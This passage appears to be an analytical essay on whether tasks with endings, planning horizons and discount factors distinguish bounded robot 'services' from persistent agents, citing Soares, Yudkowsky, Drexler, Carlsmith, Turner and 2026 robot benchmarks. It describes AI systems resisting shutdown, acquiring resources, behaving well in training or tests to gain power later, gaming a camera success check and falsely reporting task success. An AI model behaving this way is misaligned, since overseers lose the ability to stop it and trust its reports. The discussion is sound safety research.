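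The natural reply is that engineers can limit prevention to a list of actions. A heating system that predicts when people will wake up and warms the house beforehand is proactive, but it can only turn the boiler on and off, so nobody has to worry about what else it might do to keep the house warm. Agent programmers already impose such limits. In the 2014 article by Harland and colleagues, the programmer fixes R and P in advance. In one example, the rover's recovery goal is to charge to 30% and its preventive goal is to charge to 60%, so prevention just means charging early. In the toy example, the robot can't lock the box unless someone has put locking on its list of actions.

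Even if someone includes locking the box in the list, the robot gains nothing from it under k-maintainability. The child may empty the box before the robot gets to the lock, so the worst state is still n = 3 and k is still 3. Mess caused by interference doesn't count against the robot under this standard, so the robot has no reason to stop the child from interfering. If its developers instead rewarded it for the share of the day the room was tidy, it would gain a lot from locking the box. The choice of measure may therefore matter as much as the list in keeping the box open.

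I think the reply succeeds for robots whose preventive jobs someone has written down in full.

 

It is doubtful that a list of allowed actions would work for robots that plan their own steps from instructions in words. A list of movements is not enough, because the robot has to pick up, carry and put down toys to tidy at all, and it can use the same movements to put every toy on a shelf the child can't reach. The list has to name whole jobs, including where things go, such as "put the toys in the low bin" and "close the lid but don't lock it". That is practical for "watch aisle 4", where the robot only looks and reports, but people want a language-model planner in a home because it can handle situations that nobody listed. A second program could check each step against the list, but it would have to recognise that putting the toys on the high shelf prevents future mess as well as tidying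 up.

The high shelf is also awkward because a robot with no preventive goal could still use it, since a room with its toys on the shelf is tidy. A robot that considers only the present job will probably choose the bin if it is closer. A robot that has learned that using the shelf reduces tomorrow's work may choose the shelf, and its log will show an ordinary recovery job that ended in success.

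## The case that an ending does not limit effort

The third view holds that a system with a single result to reach by a fixed time may still put an absurd amount of effort into making sure of it. The first two views both treat a job with an ending as a modest one.

The usual illustration comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring in water until the workshop floods. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, imagines the enchantment as a computer program that gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the average score each available action would lead to and picks the action with the highest average it can find.

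The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. But the program works with the expected score, which is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability is always a little below 1 because the program has only evidence, such as an image from a camera that may be faulty. Another bucket might help if there is a slow leak, or if "full" turns out to mean slightly above the brim. As long as the broom has resources left, it can use them to raise the expected score.

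Adding a stopping time would not have fixed Mickey's instruction to the broom. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supposes that the broom has to fill the cauldron by 1pm and that 90% counts as full. The goal now covers one cauldron and a limited period, and its maximum score looks easy to reach, but the broom still floods the workshop. Yudkowsky's reason is Cromwell's rule, which says that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a matter of fact, so there can be an endless series of plans, each slightly more likely to succeed than the last and each more laborious. Bostrom had made the same point about an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one of his chapters, reduces the number to ten and explains that becoming more certain of the count is always worth more to such an AI than stopping.

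### How many checks the robot makes

Suppose a robot has filled the cauldron by noon, has a deadline of 13:00, and is 99% sure the cauldron is full. Suppose it can also make checks, each of which cuts the remaining doubt tenfold. A check means looking again in a different way and adding water if necessary, because looking alone would improve the robot's estimate without making the cauldron any fuller.

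| Checks made | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from the latest check | Score if each check costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | | 0.9900 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.9980 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.9979 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | 0.9970 |

A robot that only maximizes the probability in the second column keeps checking until its deadline, because every check raises that probability. If a check takes a minute, the robot makes 60 of them by 13:00, and nearly all of them raise the probability by almost nothing.

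With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the robot makes one check and stops. The first check gains 0.009, which is more than the penalty, but the second would gain only 0.0009. The exact size of the penalty makes little difference. If it were a thousand times smaller, the robot would make four checks instead of one. The robot keeps checking until the deadline only if the penalty is zero.

A threshold also works. If the robot accepts any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron, it stops at once, because it already estimates the chance at 99%.

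The tenfold cut in doubt overstates what the later checks achieve. If the camera is faulty, a second look through it reveals very little, so the easy checks soon stop helping. That makes no difference to a robot that has already stopped because another check wasn't worth the effort. A pure maximizer would turn to other sources of evidence, such as a second camera, a scale under the cauldron or another robot. Even the small goal of filling one cauldron could therefore lead a system to acquire resources.

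### Yudkowsky's definition of a task

Yudkowsky defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a limited part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. The broom with a deadline meets the conditions on space and time but fails the one on effort, because a deadline limits how long the broom works but not how much it does in that time. In an hour, it could pour in one bucket or build a thousand more brooms.

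The condition on effort is about what the goal rewards, so it differs from a cap on resources. A robot with a small battery can't do much damage in an hour, but if extra certainty always improves its score, it will use the whole battery. With the 95% threshold, effort beyond a certain amount doesn't improve the robot's score. The same is true with a penalty of 0.001 per check, since no number of checks scores better than a single check.

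Yudkowsky warns that a threshold on success does not rule out excessive side effects. Flooding the workshop would pass the test because it would also fill the cauldron with more than 95% probability. A plan that does terrible damage after 1pm would pass too, because the score doesn't cover anything after that time. Soares's fuller version of Mickey's preferences includes penalties that the program leaves out, such as −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death.

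The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for side effects, but such a penalty is hard to define. In a talk published as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky considers measuring how far the world ends up from where it would have been if the system had done nothing. One problem is that a system might cancel out the good effects of its work. For example, it could cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient still dies, to keep the death statistics the same. A home robot with this penalty might tidy the living room and then tip out an equal number of toys in the bedroom. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* adds that a system could try as hard to minimize its impact as the broom tries to fill the cauldron, so the penalty needs a threshold below which the system has no reason to reduce its impact further.

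He also warns that part of a system may have no limit on effort even if the system's main goal has one. He and Soares both give the example of a component that tries to reduce memory use as far as possible. In a household robot, it might be a mapping program that tries to make its map of the house as accurate as possible. The robot might tidy the living room in ten minutes and then spend the night driving around measuring the walls. The owner would not find the fault by checking the command or the planner's threshold.

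A limit on effort also might not last. A system that needs to reach only 95% might accept a plan in which it rewrites itself as a maximizer, or builds one, because that plan also meets the threshold. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working servant. A robot that can only pick up toys couldn't do this, but a planner with access to programming tools might be able to.

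### Efficient systems have reasons to stop

Drexler argues instead that optimizing a system for a task normally reduces the resources it uses and removes abilities that the task doesn't need. He compares such systems to race cars, which can't carry a load of passengers, and buses, which will never set a land speed record. Planning also takes computing power, so a system that developers have optimized to use little of it has less scope for working out perverse plans. Developers can even set the penalty on computing above its market price to shape the system. Drexler writes that components optimized in this way will have no computing time to spare for planning world domination.

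Drexler expects developers to build systems that maximize the last column of the table, whereas the broom maximizes the second. He and Yudkowsky agree that effort has to count against the system, but disagree about whether it will without special care. Drexler seems to be right about household robots. Batteries run down, motors wear out and owners get impatient, so any company whose robot checked one cauldron 60 times would notice and fix the problem. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the book's supplement, predicts that AI companies will not penalize excessive effort, because persistent agents are more profitable. That is plausible for an agent that does research or writes software, but much less so for a machine that stands in the kitchen while it works.

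Even so, penalizing effort in training does not guarantee that the finished robot will take effort into account. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers cannot assume that a trained model fulfils its training objective, and that if the objective is an imperfect stand-in for what they want, optimizing it hard enough can make the results worse for them. Both problems could affect a penalty on effort. A robot might learn to save energy in the homes where it trained but not in other homes. Or the developers might penalize it for using its own battery but not for using other machines, in which case it would incur the smallest penalty by sending another robot to check the cauldron.

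The supplement goes further and predicts that in a very capable system such penalties would produce only a "surface patch". Its main reason is that pushing as hard as possible towards a goal is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and stopping. It presents this as a lesson from past research on the problem, without an experiment to test it. The argument is therefore a reason for caution about future systems but weak evidence about household robots.

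### Robots that do not maximize expected utility

Another reply is that the broom is the wrong model for today's robots. An expected-utility maximizer compares its options and picks the one with the highest average score over the possible outcomes. A vision-language-action model instead produces the movements that its training has made likely, and the run ends when the planner marks the task as done or a timer expires. Drexler points out that the utility maximizer began as an idealized model of human decision-makers, and that an intelligent system need not fit it.

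Yudkowsky uses the model anyway because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying for rides in a circle. An agent without such flaws behaves as if it had consistent probabilities and a utility function. But Yudkowsky applies this argument to sufficiently advanced agents and contrasts it with describing agents in terms of learned policies, so it doesn't show that a present-day home robot will behave like the broom.

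Consistent preferences don't show that an advanced agent will put unlimited effort into a task that ends. The robot that makes one check, which lowers its score by 0.001, and then stops also has consistent preferences and maximizes expected utility. The broom goes wrong because its score counts neither effort nor the state of the workshop. We can't tell from consistency alone whether a system's score will count either one.

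Robots today can also have the opposite problem of counting a task as done when it isn't. A commenter on Arbital's page about open subproblems retells a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose team trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot placed the block so that it looked slotted to the cameras but was actually far away. This counted as success by the robot's own measure, so there was no danger of it checking too often. The commenter thinks the team fixed the problem by giving the robot information about the position of its joints.

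Only a fairly small part of the argument holds for present robots. The command "tidy the living room" does not specify how much effort to make, so engineers have to decide that with time limits, retry limits and tests for success. They would have to do the same for a standing instruction.

The argument is stronger for a more capable planner that compares plans by their estimated chance of success. "Choose the plan most likely to work" sounds sensible, and a developer could easily adopt it without noticing that it is the broom's rule. A planner that can order equipment, run software and call on other robots can nearly always find a way to raise its estimated chance of success slightly. A small penalty for using resources would stop it from continuing to do so, as in the table, provided that the penalty covers everything the planner can use.

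### "Keep the cauldron full"

Now suppose the cauldron leaks and the owner says "keep the cauldron full". The robot makes 24 runs a day, on the same schedule as the living-room robot. In each run it fills the cauldron, is 99% sure it has succeeded, and can make the same checks as before.

| Rule | Checks for "fill the cauldron by 13:00" | Checks for "keep the cauldron full" |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the probability, at no cost | As many as fit before 13:00 | As many as fit, every day |
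| Each check costs 0.001 | One | One per run |
| At least 95% sure of each run | None | None |
| At least 95% sure that no run fails | None | One per run to cover a day, four per run to cover a year |

In the first three rows, the robot with a standing instruction just repeats what it does for the single job. The maximizer does too much in both cases, and the robot with a penalty or a threshold makes a moderate effort in both. Total effort under the standing instruction has no limit, since one check per hourly run adds up to 8,760 checks a year, but the robot does no more on any later day than on the first.

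The last row is different because the threshold applies to all the runs together. If failures are independent, a robot with a 99% chance of succeeding on each run has only a 79% chance of completing a day's 24 runs without a failure. One check per run raises that to about 98%. Over a year, the robot needs four checks per run to stay above 95%, and if the instruction has no end, no fixed number of checks per run is enough. An engineer who asks for a high probability that the cauldron is always full is asking for more effort the longer the instruction stands. Setting the threshold for each run separately avoids this.

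A standing instruction can also give the robot a reason for restraint. Suppose that checks carry no penalty, but each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the robot for the rest of the day. At 11:45 there are 16 runs left, each worth about 1 point if the cauldron would otherwise drain, so the risk lowers the expected score by about 0.0016 points per check. The first check adds 0.009 points, which outweighs this loss, but the second adds only 0.0009. A pure maximizer that counts the later runs would stop after one check. If it had only the single job, it would keep checking, because a breakdown after the cauldron is full would lose it almost no points.

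But the same 16 runs mean that the robot loses more if it is switched off. Suppose each check lowers its score by 0.001 points, and the owner switches it off at 11:45, when the robot is 99% sure that the cauldron is full. Under the single job, the robot misses one worthwhile check and loses a net 0.008 points. Under the standing instruction, it also loses the 16 later runs, which are worth almost 16 points, or about 2,000 times as much. A robot that scores each run separately would lose only 0.008 points in either case.

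## The case that the line is how far ahead the system looks

On the fourth view, a system is a persistent goal-holding agent if consequences after the present run affect what it does now, and if its goals and memories carry over from one run to the next. This doesn't depend on how its instruction is worded, so a system of either kind can be given a standing instruction or a task that ends. For example, a robot that scores each run separately and one that adds up the scores of all its later runs can receive the same standing instruction, but only the second loses much, by its own scoring, when its owner switches it off.

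| | Only the present run counts, and nothing carries over | Later runs count, and goals and memories carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Terminating task | "Tidy the living room", given to a planner that starts afresh | "Find the missing jigsaw piece", over two weeks, with a record of where the robot has looked |
| Standing instruction | A timer that starts a fresh tidying run every 30 minutes | A planner that rearranges the room to make later tidying easier |

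The first view draws the line between the rows of this table, and the fourth draws it between the columns.

A robot can also meet one of the two conditions in each column without the other. If it reads a file that tells it where the blocks go and uses it only for the current job, it has memory but isn't looking ahead. Another robot may look ahead by rearranging the furniture to save work tomorrow, then lose all record of having done so. It still benefits, because the furniture stays where it is. Looking ahead seems more important for safety, because a system that ignores everything after the present run has no reason to protect its future, however much it remembers.

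### A toy box in the wrong place

Suppose the toy box stands in a far corner of the living room. Moving it closer to where the children play would take the robot 2 minutes now and save 1 minute in every later run. If the robot counts only this run, moving the box is worth −2, so it leaves the box alone. If it also counts later runs, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per run, the savings add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. Moving the box is then worth −2 + 9 = 7, so the robot moves it. The instruction and the test that ends each run are the same in both cases.

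The robot only has to look three runs ahead to justify moving the box, because those runs save 2.44 minutes after discounting, more than the move takes. But a robot with a discount factor of 2/3 or less would never move the box, even if the instruction had no end.

A discount factor of 0.9 also limits how much an endless instruction matters. An effect 24 runs later, at the same time the next day, counts for 8% of its full value, and an effect a week later counts for almost nothing.

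Moving a toy box is harmless, but the same calculation applies to the off switch. If each later run is worth 1, an action that loses 2 but stops the owner from permanently switching the robot off would also have a net value of 7.

### How training sets the horizon

In a trained robot, perhaps nobody chose the number 0.9. How much later consequences count depends on the training, including whether the training program treats a time limit as a true end, which Gymnasium calls termination, or as an interruption, which it calls truncation. Engineers often interrupt an endless task so that the learner can practice from many starting points. The learner then adds its own estimate of the reward it would collect by continuing, so it acts as though it will continue, although in training it never does.

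*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the effect in a small grid. The learner starts in a random cell, and at each step it can move one cell or stay put. It gains 50 points for reaching the top-right cell or 20 for reaching the bottom-left cell, and loses 1 for each move. An episode ends after three steps, or sooner if the learner reaches either of those cells. Pardo and colleagues trained three versions of the same learner.

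| How the learner treats the three-step limit | What it learns to do |
|---|---|
| As a true end, with no clock | Head for the nearest goal, even without enough time to get there |
| As a true end, with a clock | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, and otherwise stay put |
| As an interruption, adding the estimated value of continuing | Head for the goal that pays 50 |

From a cell two moves from the smaller goal and six from the larger, the smaller goal is worth 18 and the larger is worth 44, ignoring the slight discount. Only the smaller goal can be reached in three steps, so the learner with a clock goes there if it has time. The third learner sets off for the larger goal, although no training episode was long enough for the whole journey. It learned the route in pieces, as episodes that began beside the larger goal raised the value of the cells around it, and episodes that stopped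 on those cells passed some of that value further out. A robot could presumably learn the value of a well-placed toy box in the same way, from runs that happened to start with the box in a good place, without ever experiencing two runs in a row.

The first learner shows that stopping every episode early is not enough to make a system short-sighted. Without a clock, it can't distinguish a cell with three steps left from the same cell with one step left, so it learns an average of the cell's values in the two cases. Pardo and colleagues' formula for this average gives a cell four moves from the larger goal a value of about 12, and the learner sets out for that goal even though it can't reach it before the episode ends. An engineer who wants a robot to consider only the present run should therefore let it observe how much time is left.

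A true end also has disadvantages. In another of their tests, a simulated one-legged hopper with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, since falling over afterwards carried no penalty. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a racing car that will stop existing at the finish line has no reason to avoid a crash just beyond it. If the car learns as though the race will go on, it gives up a little speed and drives more safely near the end. A home robot with a strictly limited horizon might likewise stack the toys in a pile that collapses a minute after the run ends.

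The hopper also shows that a system can run for a long time without looking far ahead. When Pardo and colleagues treated the time limit as an interruption, a hopper trained in episodes of 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. But they used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which gives a reward 1,000 steps (about seven seconds) away a weight of only about 0.00004. The hopper was doing something like following a standing instruction while looking only a few seconds ahead.

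Engineers now have standard ways to distinguish an end from an interruption. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, gave a single "done" signal for both. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, most users treated the two as identical. Of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 (DQN is a popular learning method), only one handled them correctly. Version 0.26 replaced "done" with separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer toolkit, keeps the two signals separate and stores the last observation of each episode, so that the learner can estimate what would have followed.

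The change was meant to improve learning. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements in simulated walking robots when time limits no longer counted as ends. But a programmer who follows the current convention and stops episodes with an ordinary timer also trains the system to value what would have happened after the timer ran out.

How far the system then looks past the interruption depends on how often it acts. If an engineer trained a policy that sets joint targets 200 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an effect ten seconds later would count for about two billionths of its full value. An effect at the next check, half an hour away, would count for effectively nothing. With the same discount factor, a planner that chose an action every four seconds would give an effect at the next check about 1% of its full value, and one that made a single decision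 per run would give it 99%. A planner is therefore much more likely than such a policy to have a long horizon.

### Two meanings of "episode"

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether a model might behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. A model could do this only if it had a goal extending beyond the training episode, and Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is any stretch of activity that people would naturally call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively penalizes the model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, but it may be much shorter.

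Carlsmith illustrates the gap with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The engineer calls each day an episode. Carlsmith reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple policy-gradient learners, which adjust their behaviour directly towards higher reward, took the 1 point, so for them the incentivized episode really was a day. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which was also supposed to ignore later episodes, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith attributes this to the way Q-learning tracks the average reward that has come with each action. An agent that usually gives also usually receives 10 points from the day before, and those points raise the average reward recorded for giving.

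The robot faces the same choice with the toy box, since moving it takes extra work in this run and helps only in later ones. Whether a robot learns to move the box could therefore depend on which algorithm its engineers chose, even if they never thought of that choice as deciding how far ahead the robot looks.

Suppose a company trains a policy to copy four-minute recordings of people tidying, and an owner then runs the robot for six months. The intuitive episode in training is one recording. The incentivized episode is no longer than that, because nothing in the training depends on what happened to the room the next day. Six months of use does not lengthen the incentivized episode unless the company keeps training the robot. As Drexler's argument about bounded tasks would suggest, the training gives the policy no incentive to move the toy box for the sake of later runs, let alone to stay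 switched on.

Even so, the robot might act as if it looked further ahead. The people in the recordings think about tomorrow, and if they put the toy box somewhere convenient, the robot may copy them. It would do so out of habit, even on its last day in the house. Carlsmith describes a more deliberate version, in which supervisors immediately reward a model for actions they expect to help much later. A company might also compare several versions of its software and keep the one that left homes needing the least tidying after a month. That would select for effects over a month, although Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to have less influence than the training itself may have.

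A model can also learn a longer-term goal than its training rewards. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes, and it learns the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. Both goals may produce the same behaviour in training. He thinks this could happen because goals don't have time limits by default. A model that learns to solve a maths problem in five minutes may still "care" whether the problem gets solved in the sixth. But training penalizes the longer-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. Developers can therefore offer the model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalize it for waiting.

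Carlsmith thinks that training on longer episodes, such as a month, makes goals beyond the episode at least somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences. He admits that this is partly a hazy intuition. A goal about next year is easier to imagine in a planner built on a language model, which can already reason about next year, than in a policy that copies a few minutes of movement. Carlsmith also expects that developers may pursue long-term goals by assembling agents from trained parts, without training the agents directly on long-term results. A planner running in a standing loop would be such an agent, and an engineer could give it a long horizon just by telling it to consider the household's needs for the coming month.

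### Power and the discount factor

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) connects the planning horizon to instrumental goals mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, which model a world as a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible at a given discount factor. An agent's power in a state is, roughly, the best score it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The paper proves that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. It also proves that agents which maximize their average reward over unlimited time (a discount factor of 1) tend to avoid shutdown. This is because shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on usually leads to many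 states where it could settle.

A small example shows what the discount factor does. Suppose a robot can either switch off for good or go into the hallway, and from there into the kitchen or the living room, where it stays. Each of the four states (off, hallway, kitchen and living room) gives a random reward between 0 and 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0, only the next state counts, so staying on is better half the time. With a discount factor of 1, the hallway's reward makes no difference, and switching off is best only if it gives a higher reward than both rooms. Staying on is then better two-thirds of the time. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the probability that staying on is better is 1/2 + γ/6, or 65% at γ = 0.9. If the hallway led to 99 rooms instead of two, the probability would be 99% at a discount factor of 1 and still 50% at 0.

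This supports the fourth view, but the theorems have limits that matter for a household robot. They cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. A household robot can't see behind the sofa, and trained robots are rarely optimal. "Most reward functions" means most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, but developers don't assign rewards at random and could, for example, reward the robot for sitting switched off in a tidy room. Turner and colleagues also show that gaining power is sometimes a detour, and say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the work beyond optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, but developers still don't choose targets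 at random.

The result about shutdown also gives the first view some support. A reward that comes only once, such as a reward for a single tidying, adds nothing to an average over unlimited time. The result is therefore about agents that can keep collecting reward indefinitely, which seems closer to "keep the living room tidy" than to "tidy the living room". Still, an endless instruction isn't enough to produce the tendency to stay on, which disappears in the example when the discount factor is 0.

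### Tasks that end can last a long time

A terminating task can also give a system a lasting goal. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), describe an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which it can drop that goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of the definition. An agent has a persistent goal p if:

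1. it believes that p is false;
2. it wants p to become true at some point;
3. it continues to want this until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

"Tidy the living room" fits this definition well. If the battery runs out halfway through, the robot still has the goal after recharging. If one block is missing and the robot believes neither that the room is tidy nor that tidying it is impossible, it may keep the goal for weeks, across hundreds of runs.

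"Keep the living room tidy" fits this definition less well. While the room is tidy, the robot does not believe that p is false, so it has a persistent goal only from when it finds a mess until it clears it. A robot with a single difficult job could therefore hold a goal for longer than one that has looked after a room for years.

The definition also shows how a terminating task can go wrong when the owner cancels it. Levesque and colleagues call an agent that meets the three conditions "fanatically" committed, because it has no reason to stop if the person who wanted p changes their mind. Their full definition adds an escape condition, q, the agent's reason for having the goal. The agent can drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false. For a home robot, q could be "the owner still wants the room tidy" or an expiry date. A standing instruction with such a condition seems safer than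 a terminating task without one.

A system can, however, hold a goal for a long time without looking far ahead. The definition specifies when an agent drops its goal, but not how far into the future it considers the effects of its actions. A robot could search for a jigsaw piece for two weeks by checking one cupboard per run, with no plan beyond the next cupboard. The fourth view needs both of its conditions because persistence across runs becomes worrying mainly when the system also chooses its present actions to protect later runs.

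### Endings are easier to check than horizons

The main objection to this view is practical. A trained robot's planning horizon can't be read directly, whereas anyone can check whether an instruction has an end, and a company or regulator could require one. Carlsmith accepts that the incentivized episode is harder to define and measure than the intuitive one, and he worries that readers will confuse the two and feel more reassured than they should. Even a robot's developers have trouble finding this line, so it may not help a buyer much in deciding whether the robot is a service or an agent.

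The reply is that an ending is easy to check but doesn't settle the question. The two robots with the toy box have the same instruction and the same stopping point, so a rule about endings would treat them alike. Developers can also learn something about a system's horizon by checking which discount factor they used, whether the training program treated time limits as ends, and whether the room was reset between episodes. Carlsmith suggests starting with such details and then running experiments.

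A tester could put the toy box in the far corner, tell the robot how many runs are left before it leaves the house, and vary that number. A robot that considers only the present run should never move the box. If it moves the box whenever at least three runs remain, and its choices follow the sum above, its discount factor must be higher than 0.81. If it moves the box even on its last run, it is probably copying a habit from its training.

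A robot that never moves the box is harder to interpret, because it may not plan far enough ahead or may not have noticed that moving the box would help. The tester could rule out the second explanation by changing the setup so that moving the box saves time within the present run, and seeing whether the robot moves it.

Such tests are less reliable for more capable systems. Carlsmith warns that a model that understands its situation might turn down a trade between present and future reward because it expects developers to penalize the trade. A planner could leave the box in the corner for the same reason, and the tester would wrongly conclude it had a short horizon. A task with an ending has a practical advantage here, because a separate program can stop the run on time without knowing how far ahead the planner looks.

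## Whether robots can tell that a job is done, or that none was given

An ending can distinguish a service from an agent only if the robot detects it. If the robot's software never detects that the living room is tidy, the robot continues until a timer stops it. Under a standing instruction, the software has to assess the room more often, at each of the 24 daily checks.

The evidence is therefore relevant both to the view that tasks differ from standing instructions because they end, and to the view that a standing instruction is a series of jobs that each end. Most of the evidence is from 2026, and much of it comes from simulation.

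### Doing the job and knowing it

Most robot tests record only whether the robot succeeded. If the task is to turn on a lamp, a robot that never reaches the lamp gets the same score as one that turns it on and then wanders off until time runs out. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called VIGIL that distinguishes these two cases.

VIGIL puts a model in control of a simulated robot in a simulated house. At each step the model receives one image from the robot's camera and chooses whether to move, look up or down, act on an object, or report. It isn't told whether its last action worked. To finish properly it has to file a report, such as "success" or "fail", or "on" or "off" if it was asked about the state of a lamp. It has between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the task. Chen and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes, split equally among eight kinds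 of task, from pointing at a visible object to clearing an obstacle out of the way.

Each model gets two scores: the share of episodes that end with the house in the right state, and the share in which the model has also reported correctly.

| Model | House in the right state | Right state and correct report | More common fault in ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report (24.6% of episodes) |
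| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report (37.2%) |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report (66.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | False report (54.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report (69.9%) |

Doubao and InternVL did the physical work almost equally well, but Doubao's success rate was more than twice as high. InternVL got the house into the right state in 399 episodes but reported correctly in only 174 of them. In 201 of the other 225, it never reported and spent most of its remaining steps moving around. Gemini, the best model overall, had a success rate only slightly below its score for the physical work.

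GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite fault of reporting success too soon. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 65% to 88% of each model's false claims of success came when it had made no progress. Claude's two scores are close only because it seldom got the house into the right state and so had few successes to lose.

A home robot that never stops is easier to fix than one that stops too early. An engineer can set a time limit, so that the robot wastes only a few minutes driving around a tidy room. A time limit doesn't help when the robot reports success and returns to its charger with blocks still on the floor.

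To test whether the models failed to report because they got stuck behind furniture and ran out of steps, Chen and colleagues added two signals, one for a blocked path and one for an object out of reach. Gemini's success rate rose by 13 percentage points. InternVL ran into obstacles 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but its success rate rose by only 1.5 points and it failed to report about as often as before. Claude made far fewer false reports, but it ran out of steps more often, and its success rate rose by less than a point. Better movement mainly helps a model that can already detect when it has finished.

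In one of the eight tasks, which closely resembles a check on the living room, the robot faces an object and has to report its state without changing anything. Gemini had the answer in view in 95.2% of these episodes and reported it correctly in 90.4%, so it failed in about one in twenty of the episodes where it could see the answer. GPT-5.4 failed in more than one in five such episodes.

Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are probably out of date. Chen and colleagues also caution that requiring a report may bring out faults that a plain "stop" command would not, and that they haven't tested physical robots. But the finding that doing a job and recognizing when it is done are separate skills doesn't depend on the exact scores.

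### Moving when nobody has asked

VIGIL tests the kind of model that serves as a planner, but the policy below the planner has a more basic problem. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six policies instructions that called for no action and measured whether the robot arm stayed still.

The tests used a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm can do ten tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. Each policy started from the same 200 arrangements of objects, with the same random seeds, so that only the instruction differed. The instruction could be a real task, an empty string, "do something" or "xxx". Some policies also received requests that were impossible in that kitchen, such as "paint the cabinet red". An arm counted as still if it moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed no task.

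With an empty instruction, all six policies moved the arm in all 200 episodes. Five of them also completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes.

The instruction determined which task the arm did, but not whether it moved. When Jang and colleagues gave two of the policies the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the policies did that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. When the same two policies received an impossible request, they never stayed still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

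Jang and colleagues tried three remedies.

| Remedy | When there was no task | When there was a real task | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction | No policy ever stayed still | One policy's success rate fell from 75.5% to 1.0% | Three policies completed more unrequested tasks than before |
| Compare the planned movement with the plan for an empty instruction, and hold the arm if they nearly match | Five policies stayed still in 96% to 100% of episodes | Those five wrongly stayed still for at most 5% of instructions | The sixth, π0.5, stayed still for 22% of real tasks and moved for 34% of "xxx" instructions |
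| Train the policy on examples of staying still | No unrequested task in 1,800 episodes | No measured loss | The arm often drifted in two of three training runs, and all three still acted on requests for absent objects |

The comparison in the second row works best, but engineers would have to retest it for every new policy. The extra training taught the policy what a missing task looks like as text, but not to check whether the kitchen contained the object named in the instruction.

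Robot policies have trouble waiting when they have no task because their training data contains no examples of it. Engineers train them on recorded demonstrations, each of which begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some engineers also delete the moments when the robot isn't moving. This probably also explains why policies keep moving after they finish a task, since the recordings stop just when the robot would have to stand still.

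So the pause between jobs has to come from outside the policy. In the living-room robot it comes from the standing loop, which doesn't run the policy between 10:35 and 11:00. The check at 11:00 is harder. If the room is tidy and the planner passes on the instruction "tidy the room if necessary", the policy may well treat the condition as part of a task and move something, as the policies did with "if no task is given do not move". The planner therefore has to decide whether the room needs tidying, and send the policy nothing if it doesn't.

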